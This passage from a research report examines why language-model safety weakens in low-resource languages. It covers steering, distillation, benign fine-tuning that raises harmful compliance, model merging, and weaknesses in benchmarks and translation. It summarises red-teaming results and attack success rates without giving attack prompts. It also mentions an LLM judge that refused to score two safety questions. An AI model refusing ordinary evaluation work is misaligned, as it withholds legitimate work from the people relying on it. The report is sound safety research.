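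Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, took a similar measurement in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and got a much bleaker result. They calculated how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts reappears in another language:

retained signal = (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>other</sub>) ÷ (*r*<sub>English</sub> · *r*<sub>English</sub>) × 100%

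Each *r* is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones in that language. A score of 100% would mean the signal along the English direction was as strong as in English. Versions of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language pairs. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27%.

A weak signal can still give a high AUC. If all the Amharic scores lie close together, a gap one-twentieth the size of the English one may be enough to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. But six of the twelve figures for translated prompts were negative, including Qwen2.5's in Amharic and Swahili, which means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. That would normally put AUC below 0.5.

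The two studies therefore conflict on at least some of the same languages and the same model family. They used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages while Oppong and colleagues used only English, but neither paper shows which difference matters. Aziz and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they changed the activations and saw refusals change. Oppong and colleagues' evidence is correlational, and they warn that their measurements may be distorted because models split Amharic into so many tokens.

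Oppong and colleagues also argue that the models do encode the harmful concepts. Literal translations and versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture shifted activations in almost the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.95 out of 1. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they measured both shifts from the same harmless prompts, which makes the shifts more alike. A shared topic could have the same effect.

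### Where the 49 to 50% figure comes from

Lucas and colleagues' main evidence for a pretraining bottleneck is that reward models pick the better answer only 49 to 50% of the time in low-resource languages. They cite two studies, but the figure comes from only one. In that study, Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on machine-translated comparisons. It scored 63.3% in high-resource languages and 49.4% in the same five low-resource languages, from Hausa to Halh. With an extra training technique, it scored 65.9% and 49.9%.

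The other study, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), found a gap but no results close to chance. It tested 25 reward models in 23 languages, none from sub-Saharan Africa. The ten best models had average accuracies between 68.1% and 83.5%. Across all the models, average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, scored at least 81.9% in every language.

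Newer reward models do even better on this benchmark, according to *CroCo* (2026). But *CroCo* and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), another study of automated evaluators, rely on M-RewardBench's languages, so they don't show whether a current reward model can judge an answer in Hausa or Igbo.

Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs replication. But elsewhere they write that reward models perform at chance in low-resource languages "regardless of model scale", a claim that can't be established from one reward model from the Llama 2 period.

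The reward model's chance-level scoring also doesn't fully explain Shen and colleagues' own results. When they applied RLHF to the model they had already fine-tuned on good answers, its harmful rate rose from 70.6% to 78.0% in low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 66.0% in high-resource ones, where the reward model was better than chance.

Lucas and colleagues tested 20 models as classifiers of harmful content in English dialects, which share most of their pretraining data with standard English. Average accuracy was 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples cut the difference to 0.2 points or less, but the classifiers still missed more harmful content for speakers of six dialects, by about 6 points. Lucas and colleagues see this remainder as proof of a bottleneck, but it is more striking that fine-tuning closed nearly all of the accuracy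 gap without new pretraining.

### Can both explanations hold?

If a model can distinguish harmful prompts in a language but does not refuse them, its internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts should be easy to tell apart, and a small adjustment should restore refusals. If the cause is instead inadequate pretraining in the language, those representations should overlap, safety examples should help little, and pretraining on more text in the language should narrow the gap with English.

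There is little direct evidence for that last prediction. Shen and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow.

The two explanations are still compatible, since one describes a finished model and the other describes how it came to be that way. Too little Khmer text in pretraining could be why harmful Khmer prompts score too low to trigger a refusal. How much each explanation accounts for may also differ between languages. Shen and colleagues' training experiments included none of Aziz and colleagues' six low-resource languages. Kamba, which has very little text online, may lack a signal that Swahili has.

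The evidence contradicts Lucas and colleagues' stronger claim that safety work after pretraining is "structurally ineffective" in these languages, since two remedies applied after pretraining had large effects.

### Steering a finished model

Aziz and colleagues' remedy changes the model's activations, not its parameters. They train a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, then set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. If the classifier labels a user's prompt harmful, the software adds the harmfulness direction to the prompt's activations, which pushes the model towards refusing. Otherwise, the software removes the direction.

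Across the three models and six low-resource languages, refusals rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. An LLM judge counted the refusals, and a human check found that it tended to overcount, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

The results vary widely around these averages. Gemma's refusals of harmful Swahili prompts rose from 86.2% to 96.7%, but Llama's in Amharic reached only 32.3%. Qwen's refusals of harmless Sinhala prompts more than doubled, from 11.6% to 25.6%, and for a health service the added safety would not justify that increase. Steering failed on Gemma mostly because the classifier missed the harmful prompt, and on Qwen mostly because the model answered even after the classifier caught it.

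The method needs little computing power. Aziz and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single rented graphics card, and steering slowed responses by about 2% or less. A small team would need a fluent speaker to write or check the 64 prompts, a larger set of prompts to test the result, and an engineer who can alter how the model runs. The target-language prompts are worth paying for, because without them the steered Llama was less selective than the original model. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so a charity could use it on an open-weight model but not on one it rents through a company's interface.

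### Teaching refusals in many languages

Lucas and colleagues favour a remedy called safety context distillation. *Aya Model* (2024) describes its use on Aya, an open model with 13 billion parameters that covers 101 languages. The developers instructed an early version of Aya to refuse harmful requests and collected its refusals in each language. They then fine-tuned the final model on the same requests and refusals with the instruction removed, so that it learned to refuse without being told to. They used 1,360 requests per language, many of them machine-translated.

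Human reviewers judged that Aya gave harmful answers to 89–90% of test requests in Arabic, English and Hindi before this training and 4–11% afterwards. In Scottish Gaelic, with GPT-4 as the judge, the rate fell from 71% to about 10%. These falls look far larger than those from steering, but Aya had no safety training to begin with, whereas Aziz and colleagues started with models that already refused most harmful requests in English. Some of the test requests also came from the same collection as the training ones, so Aya may do less well on unfamiliar requests.

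Lucas and colleagues present this method as a pretraining step, but Aya's developers used it during fine-tuning. Pretraining still mattered, because their base model had already learned from text in all 101 languages. The result therefore supports a weaker version of the bottleneck argument, that once a model has been trained on enough text in a language, a modest number of safety examples can make it much safer in that language.

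Safety training lowered Aya's scores on standard tests of general performance by 0.2 to 3.2 points. On ordinary prompts, reviewers preferred the original model's answers 36% of the time and the safer model's 28%, with the rest tied.

Most charities cannot afford to retrain a 13-billion-parameter model on its full set of instructions. A cheaper option is to choose a base model that already handles the language and add translated refusals to the LoRA fine-tuning that an organization adapting a model, such as Jacaranda, already does. Shen and colleagues found that LoRA reduced harmful answers about as much as full fine-tuning, but neither study shows that this option would match Aya's results.

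*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes several other ways to improve safety in these languages. Shin and Hwang copied safety-related layers from a well-trained model into one specialised in a low-resource language, with no further training. Bu and colleagues added a training objective that makes a model represent the same prompt similarly across languages, so it doesn't need sample answers in each one.

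Training a model on refusals copied from a stronger model can also make it less safe. Researchers found that training open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini raised the success rate of attacks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the refusals were ambiguous. Filtering those out made the increase smaller, so a team that copies refusals should have a fluent speaker read them before training on them.

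## What happens to safety when an open model is adapted to a new language?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral became easier to attack after training on maths problems, sentiment labels or computer code. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which harmless training on new languages also weakened safety. Later work found that such training can either weaken or strengthen safety, depending on the model and the language, so anyone adapting a model has to measure the effect.

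### Why adapt a model, and how

Adaptation can make a small model as good as a much larger one. On Chichewa tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 averaged 36.9% before Zamir and colleagues adapted it and 50.9% afterwards. The 27-billion-parameter version, which costs far more to run, averaged 49.9%. Fewer than 4% of people in Malawi speak English, so most Chichewa speakers there can't use an English service instead.

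Public bodies also want models that reflect local culture, and adapting one costs much less than training a large model from scratch. LatamGPT, a model for Latin America, cost US$550,000, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). Some developers recommend adaptation as a precaution. In its model card for Llama 3.1, hosted by NVIDIA, Meta strongly discourages using the model in unsupported languages without fine-tuning and other safeguards.

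Teams with enough text usually begin with continued pretraining, in which the model resumes predicting the next token, now mostly in the new language. AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, describes this step in *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), its report on two models for Southeast Asia. It trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens in 114 hours, using 32 high-end chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $11,000, excluding staff, data and failed attempts. More text does not solve every problem, because the model splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION model did, which limits how much it can learn from the same text.

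Fine-tuning on prompts and answers comes next. Many adapters use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which leaves each original matrix of parameters *W* unchanged and adds a small correction:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters, but with *r* = 16, *B* and *A* together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The computer has to hold training calculations in memory only for these parameters, and whoever adapts the model can store the result as a small separate file. The ratio *α*/*r* scales the correction.

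LoRA takes fewer resources than training every parameter, but it can produce a weaker model. When Zamir and colleagues continued pretraining their 4-billion-parameter model on Chichewa, its average score rose from 40.0% to 43.6% with LoRA at rank 64, to 49.6% at rank 512, and to 51.8% when they trained every parameter. Changing only a few parameters can still change a model's safety substantially.

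### A thousand harmless examples

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmless data in different languages affects safety. They generated 1,000 English prompts and answers, checked that none touched on a safety topic, and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then used LoRA to fine-tune six chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

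Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned each model in each of the nine languages at two training lengths, using three random seeds for each length. With the six originals and 27 extra versions for checking the settings, this made 357 models. They tested these on 440 harmful prompts, both in English and in the language of fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the three smallest models complied with before and after one pass through the training data.

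| Model | Fine-tuned in | English test, before | English test, after | Same-language test, before | Same-language test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.8 |
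| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 | 69.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 4.8 |

After training in Hindi, Llama complied with more harmful prompts in English and fewer in Hindi. Gemma-3-4B had the largest relative rise in compliance, complying with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts after training in Portuguese. Hawkins and colleagues found that the same model generally complied with fewer harmful English prompts after training in other languages. Someone adapting the model who tested it only in English could have concluded that it had become safer.

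In two-thirds of cases, compliance in the fine-tuning language rose by a larger factor than it did when the same model was trained and tested in English. Most models complied less often outside English to begin with, so a small rise can produce a large ratio. Gemma-3-1B's compliance rose 2.5-fold in Hindi and 2.2-fold in English, but the English rise was larger in percentage points (35, against 25 in Hindi).

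General capability did not predict the change in harmful compliance. As compliance rose, scores on a short knowledge test tended to rise for Gemma-3-1B but fell for Llama-3.2-1B. The size of the change inside the model did not predict it either. In five of the six models, training in English shifted the internal difference between harmful and harmless prompts the most, but often changed compliance the least.

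Harmful compliance can also fall because the model has lost general ability. Qwen3-0.6B complied less with harmless requests too, which suggests that its lower rates in the table partly reflect such a loss. When Hawkins and colleagues extended training to five passes, harmful compliance often dropped to zero across the models, apparently because their general abilities had collapsed.

### How far the result reaches

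Hawkins and colleagues deliberately chose settings that change a model quickly, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and *α*/*r* = 8. At a gentler *α*/*r* = 2, the Portuguese-trained Gemma-3-1B complied with 36.8% of harmful English prompts, down from 72.0% at *α*/*r* = 8. Its compliance in Portuguese still rose from 17.7% to 42.5%, so the faster settings explain much of the increase in compliance, but not all of it.

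The measurements are least reliable for the languages most like those that commercial labs neglect. Native speakers checked all the translated test prompts, but software translated the models' answers back into English before another model graded them. Those back-translations were accurate at least 91% of the time in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. In a sample of the Irish training data, 17% was also inaccurate. Irish is the study's only language in class 2 of Joshi and colleagues' scale, the class that includes Swahili, and the study includes no languages from the lower classes, 0 and 1.

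National projects mostly use larger models. In a smaller test with gentle settings, Hawkins and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in English and Hindi. Llama again complied more often when tested in English, and the Qwen models less often. So the effect persists at 14 billion parameters, but there is no comparable test at 70 or 120 billion. National projects also train on billions of tokens and often add their own instruction training, so the percentages from training on a thousand examples shouldn't be applied to them.

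An outside audit of older models gives more direct evidence. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two adaptations of Llama 3 8B, Typhoon for Thai and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, by combining ten harmful requests with 75 attack templates. The attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time on Meta's model and two to three times as often on the adapted ones. Typhoon did write more fluent Thai, which native speakers rated 3.0 out of 5, compared with 1.0 for Meta's model, but it did slightly worse on a Thai exam.

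The exact rates are uncertain because the test used only ten underlying requests and one method of attack. The adapted models may also never have had Meta's safety training to lose, if their developers started from Meta's base version of Llama and not its chat version.

### A worked example in Chichewa and Māori

Zamir and colleagues took that route with Gemma 3. They trained Google's pretrained base model further on 433 million tokens for Chichewa or 745 million for Māori, and then fine-tuned it on instructions. About a third of the pretraining mix was real text in the target language, a third was translated from English, and a third was English.

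They then merged the result with Google's chat model, combining the parameters of the two models without further training:

*M* = *G*<sub>base</sub> + *a*(*G*<sub>chat</sub> − *G*<sub>base</sub>) + *b*(*E* − *G*<sub>base</sub>)

*G*<sub>base</sub> and *G*<sub>chat</sub> are Google's base and chat models, and *E* is the model for the new language. For Chichewa, Zamir and colleagues used *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6. Because these weights add up to 1, the base model cancels out and the merged model is a weighted average, 40% Google's chat model and 60% the Chichewa model. They chose these weights for the best average performance in Chichewa and English, not for safety.

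Merging brought back much of the chat model's behaviour. On ToxiGen, an English toxicity test where higher is better, Google's 4-billion-parameter chat model scored 81.5, the unmerged Chichewa model 42.5 and the merged one 77.6. Zamir and colleagues say the merged model retained the original's safety characteristics. But the unmerged model was built from the base version, so its low score reflects the lack of Google's chat training more than the effect of Chichewa text on a safe model.

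The match is also less close on RealToxicityPrompts, an English test of how often a model continues a text in a toxic way. Lower scores are better. Google's model scored 0.35, the unmerged Chichewa model 4.79 and the merged one 1.44, which is low but still four times the original. The 12-billion-parameter Chichewa model's score also rose fourfold after merging, from 0.21 to 0.85, although the model did slightly better than Google's on ToxiGen and a test of social bias.

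All three safety tests were in English, and none measured whether the models refuse harmful requests. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee robust safety across languages, and that later training can reverse safety training. They call for separate tests of harmful requests, bias and toxicity in each language, including material its speakers have written. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) warns that merging can also pass on faults in either of the original models. The *SafeMERGE* method (2025) merges only the layers that have moved away from safe behaviour.

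Inuktitut has too little text for this kind of training, so Zamir and colleagues left the language model unchanged and built a translation system around it. They did not run safety tests on this setup, in which a translation error could make the model refuse a harmless question or answer a harmful one.

### What national and regional projects disclose

AI Singapore publishes the most detailed results. Its test suite, *SEA-HELM* (2025), originally tested safety only through toxicity detection in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino. The version used for *SEA-LION-v4.8* in September 2026 checks whether a model can recognise unsafe or culturally inappropriate prompts and responses in seven languages. The scores below are adjusted for guessing, and higher is better.

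| Language | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, 30B | SEA-LION, 30B | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, 120B | SEA-LION, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 32.8 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 54.4 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 27.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.7 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 40.5 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

After adaptation, the smaller model's overall score on the suite rose from 46.9 to 51.6, but its average safety score fell from 30.2 to 29.0. The Indonesian safety score fell at both model sizes, even though Indonesian had one of the highest weights in the training mix. The larger model's safety score in Tamil rose sharply, probably because it understood the language much better. Its score on Tamil language understanding also rose, from 17.9 to 80.0.

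The table is useful evidence of uneven change. But Aziz and colleagues found that a model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, so a deployer can't tell from the scores how often either model gives harmful help.

AI Singapore's model card for another model in the same series, *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, states that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and tells users to do their own safety fine-tuning. The model is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, whose predecessor did very well in Neuwinger and colleagues' test, but a deployer cannot assume that the adapted version behaves as well.

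Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, has promised more documentation for its model LatamGPT than it has published. The model is Llama 3.1 70B with further pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English, according to *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026). CENIA released it for uses that include commercial ones, and according to the model card, a technical report on evaluation methods and limitations would follow "soon". The blogger vgaraujov found in *Local Knowledge at a Price* that LatamGPT scored below the original Llama on all but one of a set of general tests. The tests measured ability rather than safety, but the results show that adaptation can make even a 70-billion-parameter model worse in some respects.

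Adding safety training at the end can help, though it doesn't always work. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on a model for European Portuguese, describes a round of preference training that cut successful attacks by more than half on three tests. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) report that they tried the same method, direct preference optimisation, three times on a small Brazilian Portuguese model without success. They also found that their LLM judge had refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer, and that the project's earlier reports had silently left those questions out.

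### What to measure before and after

A team adapting an open model should first test the developer's chat model, even if it plans to train from the base version, because users could have used the chat model instead. It should then test the adapted model with the same prompts and settings after fine-tuning, and again after any merging. Otherwise, it can't tell which step caused a change.

Besides the rate of harmful compliance, a health service needs to know how often the model refuses ordinary questions about bleeding or medicines, whether it understands them, and whether its answers are correct. If harmful compliance and the quality of ordinary answers both fall, the model has probably become worse rather than safer. Whoever adapts the model should also count the responses that the judge leaves unscored and have a fluent speaker read some of them.

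An adapter also needs about 435 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful compliance from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Hawkins and colleagues' test was almost exactly that size. Repeating the run a few times helps show how much the answers vary by chance, but it doesn't replace a wider range of prompts.

The tests should cover the fine-tuning language, English, and any other language users are likely to write in, including mixtures. For a service like PROMPTS in Kenya, that means at least Swahili, English and Sheng. English prompts and graders already exist and cost little to use, so a small budget should go mainly to reviewers fluent in the other languages.

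## Why do safety evaluations miss or misread these languages?

Most multilingual safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) cover only 10 to 20 languages. That estimate comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body that large AI developers set up. Someone adapting a model for Luganda or Chichewa will therefore rarely find a ready-made safety test. Existing tests often rely on translated English prompts and automated grading, and both can make a model look safer than it is.

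### Which languages the tests cover

English appears in safety research almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 from the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main academic society for language technology. A little over 200 of them concerned the safety of language models. English-only papers outnumbered those covering other languages by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Work on other languages also grew, but more slowly.

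Languages such as Swahili and Telugu mostly appeared in studies of many languages, which have little room to examine any one closely. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. The true imbalance may be somewhat smaller, because Yong and colleagues searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety" and would have missed a study of hate speech in Amharic whose abstract used neither word.

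*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of which measure safety and 10 general ability. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 ability benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu included the ability benchmarks partly as examples of good method, so the sample isn't representative. But it shows that researchers can collect original test material in these languages, and have done so more often to measure ability than safety. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa have almost no safety benchmarks.

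A benchmark can include a language without covering the way people use it. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 don't account for dialects or code-switching, where people mix languages in one conversation or sentence. Two of the three that treat such variation as central were built for Singapore. Only five measure false refusals systematically. Of all 37 benchmarks, 34 test only text, so nearly all of them fail to cover a service like PROMPTS, which has a voice line in Swahili and Sheng.

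Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of its design. When the second author rescored 12 of them, the new scores matched the originals exactly only 51% of the time. The individual scores are therefore rough, though simple counts, such as how many benchmarks use only text, should be more reliable.

### What developers report

Developers usually publish a system card or technical report with a model, describing their own tests. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models that had such a report by May 2025. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers) in more than one language.

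Some developers now report more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, gives results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, with minimal differences between them. This is good evidence for those seven languages, but none is low-resource. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, warns that the models' output quality varies by language. It lists two multilingual tests, GMMLU and MILU, among its measures of capability.

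Readers can mistake good results on a multilingual knowledge test for evidence of safety. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a 2025 model that sorts content according to a written safety policy, with a translated general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that the exam does not directly assess how well the model classifies content. Google tested Gemma 3 for safety only in English.

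For a Hausa or Luganda service, these documents mostly show how a model behaves in other languages. They may help a deployer choose which models to test first, but they can't replace a test in the users' language.

### Why so few languages get tested

Fluent reviewers are hard to find, even for researchers who try to hire them. Nawal and colleagues, whose study of AI agents included Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, could not find suitable native speakers to check their translated requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* had only two reviewers per language. It also used a linguist to correct machine translations into Yoruba because there were too few qualified people to translate from scratch.

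Reviewers also cost money. For RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages, professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour for adapting the prompts. AfriHate, a collection of about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, required more than 20 institutions and outside funding. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports that researchers in Rwanda paid senior clinicians about $9.17 for each answer they rated. The clinicians rated 416 cases in English but only 108 in Kinyarwanda.

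At the Rwandan rate, paying two clinicians to rate 435 answers each, roughly the number needed to detect a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10%, would cost about $8,000. That covers one version of one model in one language. Reviewers without medical training would cost less but could not judge whether advice about bleeding was right.

Academic incentives favour English too. Yong and colleagues found that safety papers on a single non-English language were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear in workshops, which are usually less prestigious than main conferences. They suspect that conference reviewers prefer papers on many languages to detailed studies of one, but they could not compare rejection rates because they saw only published papers. Researchers also tend to treat English as the default. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while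 every paper on other languages did.

Test coverage tends to depend more on funding and institutions than on the number of speakers. Mustafa and Wu found that Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali, which have some of the most extensive tests by native speakers, had dedicated institutional investment. Singapore, a small country whose government funds AI safety work, has better tests for language mixing than India or Nigeria, where it is just as common.

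### What translation loses

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to add a language, and 25 of Mustafa and Wu's 37 benchmarks mix translated, computer-generated and original text in some combination. But translation can change a prompt's meaning. SafetyBench, a Chinese and English test, first used ChatGPT for translation, but ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages and toned down others. SafetyBench then switched to a different translation service, but still dropped an entire category on sensitive topics because the Chinese and English answers differed too much.

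Translation software can have very high error rates in some languages. LinguaSafe, a benchmark in twelve languages, started with errors in 71% of its Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Combining language models with human correction cut these rates to 12% and 3%. A harmful request that loses its meaning in translation usually produces a harmless answer, so the model is scored as safe.

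Translation errors distort published results less when researchers check their translations carefully. Nawal and colleagues found that ten models agreed to use a web tool for harmful requests 27.5 percentage points more often in Igbo than in English. The gap was 23.3 points when they kept only requests whose translations had passed automated checks for faithfulness to the original. Zhang and colleagues traced only about 1% of the variation in their results to translation quality. So translation errors can change the size of a gap, but they probably don't explain most of the gaps that careful studies report.

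Even a faithful translation can't include a harm missing from the English original. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, has seven categories of local harm, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the country's founding philosophy. None of the seven appears in two widely used international lists of harms. CultureGuard adapted English material by changing local references, for example replacing American social security numbers with Aadhaar, India's identity number. That makes a privacy question sound Indian but doesn't add dangers particular to India. A maternal health test translated from English is similarly unlikely to ask about a herbal remedy sold only in East African markets.

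Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 53% of the time with prompts from FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark based partly on Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two simpler tests. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that models can pass translated tests and still fail on local norms. But the simpler tests were also in Chinese, and FLAMES prompts are worded to be more difficult, so their cultural content may explain only part of the difference.

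IndoSafety gives clearer evidence because it compared formal Indonesian with colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave substantially more unsafe answers in the other four. Translated tests can miss these failures because translators tend to write more formally than people usually do when texting a health line.

Prompts that native speakers write from scratch also have weaknesses. AraSafe collected 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. In some AfriHate languages, fewer than 200 items counted as hate speech, too few for precise results. A team with a small budget can reasonably translate prompts about harms that occur everywhere and pay local people to write the rest.

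### When incomprehension looks like safety

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may repeat it, change the subject or produce nonsense. A test that counts only harmful answers will record all of these as safe. To avoid that mistake, testers need to check whether the model understood the prompt before classifying its response.

In the October 2026 study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, researchers compiled 400 harmful prompts in English, 228 of them newly written about Nigerian situations, and translated them into both languages. They sent all three versions to six models. Native speakers then scored 2,160 of the responses, about 120 for each model in each language, on whether the response was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the prompt. The table gives percentages for English and Yoruba.

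| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba | Refused, English | Refused, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 68 | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 98 | 92 | 69 | 55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 50 | 72 | 47 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 74 | 31 | 38 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 82 | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 99 | 8 | 34 | 1 |

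Qwen3 32B understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts, yet it would rank as the best choice for a Yoruba service if models were judged only by their harmful answers. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of the prompts, and its rate of harmful answers was 28%, more than double its English rate. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the prompts in all three languages and still gave few harmful answers.

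Aya 101 gave harmful answers to 60% of prompts in English and 25% in Yoruba, but the share of prompts it understood fell in almost the same proportion, from 68% to 28%. If all the harmful answers came from prompts that the model had understood, it gave harmful answers to 88% of understood prompts in English (60 ÷ 68) and 89% in Yoruba (25 ÷ 28). On that assumption, the drop in harmful answers comes entirely from incomprehension.

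Models sometimes give harmful answers to prompts they haven't understood. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so some of its harmful answers must have come from prompts it had not understood. A model may pick up a few words and produce an insult or a dangerous instruction without understanding the request.

The study's measure of comprehension also has a problem. It scored GPT-4o mini higher in Yoruba (72%) than in English (50%), which is hard to believe. The model refused 47% of the English prompts, and the reviewers may have marked many of those refusals as not understood, since a short refusal gives little sign of whether the model understood the prompt. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts but scored 98% on comprehension. The scores are useful for spotting a collapse like Qwen's, but not for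 comparing models that refuse at very different rates.

Testing comprehension separately avoids this difficulty. Nawal and colleagues asked each model to summarise a request's goal in English and label its intent, without carrying it out. Four open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, correctly summarised the goals of 99.2% of harmful requests written in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Larger open-weight models and commercial models correctly summarised 60.1% to 94.7% in those four languages.

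The small models' harmful answers, counted after they had fetched a web page, fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in the four languages. But they did not refuse more often. Refusals stayed near 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from about 8% to 22%. After leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text, Nawal and colleagues split the rest by whether the model had understood the translated version:

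- Where it had understood, harmful answers were about as common in the four languages (71.0%) as for the same requests in English (67.9%).
- Where it had not understood, they fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7%.

Even when a small model failed the comprehension check, more than half its answers were harmful. It had been given a web page containing dangerous material and could pass that on without understanding the request. Failing to understand requests lowers a model's measured rate of harm, but it is poor protection and also makes the model useless for ordinary questions.

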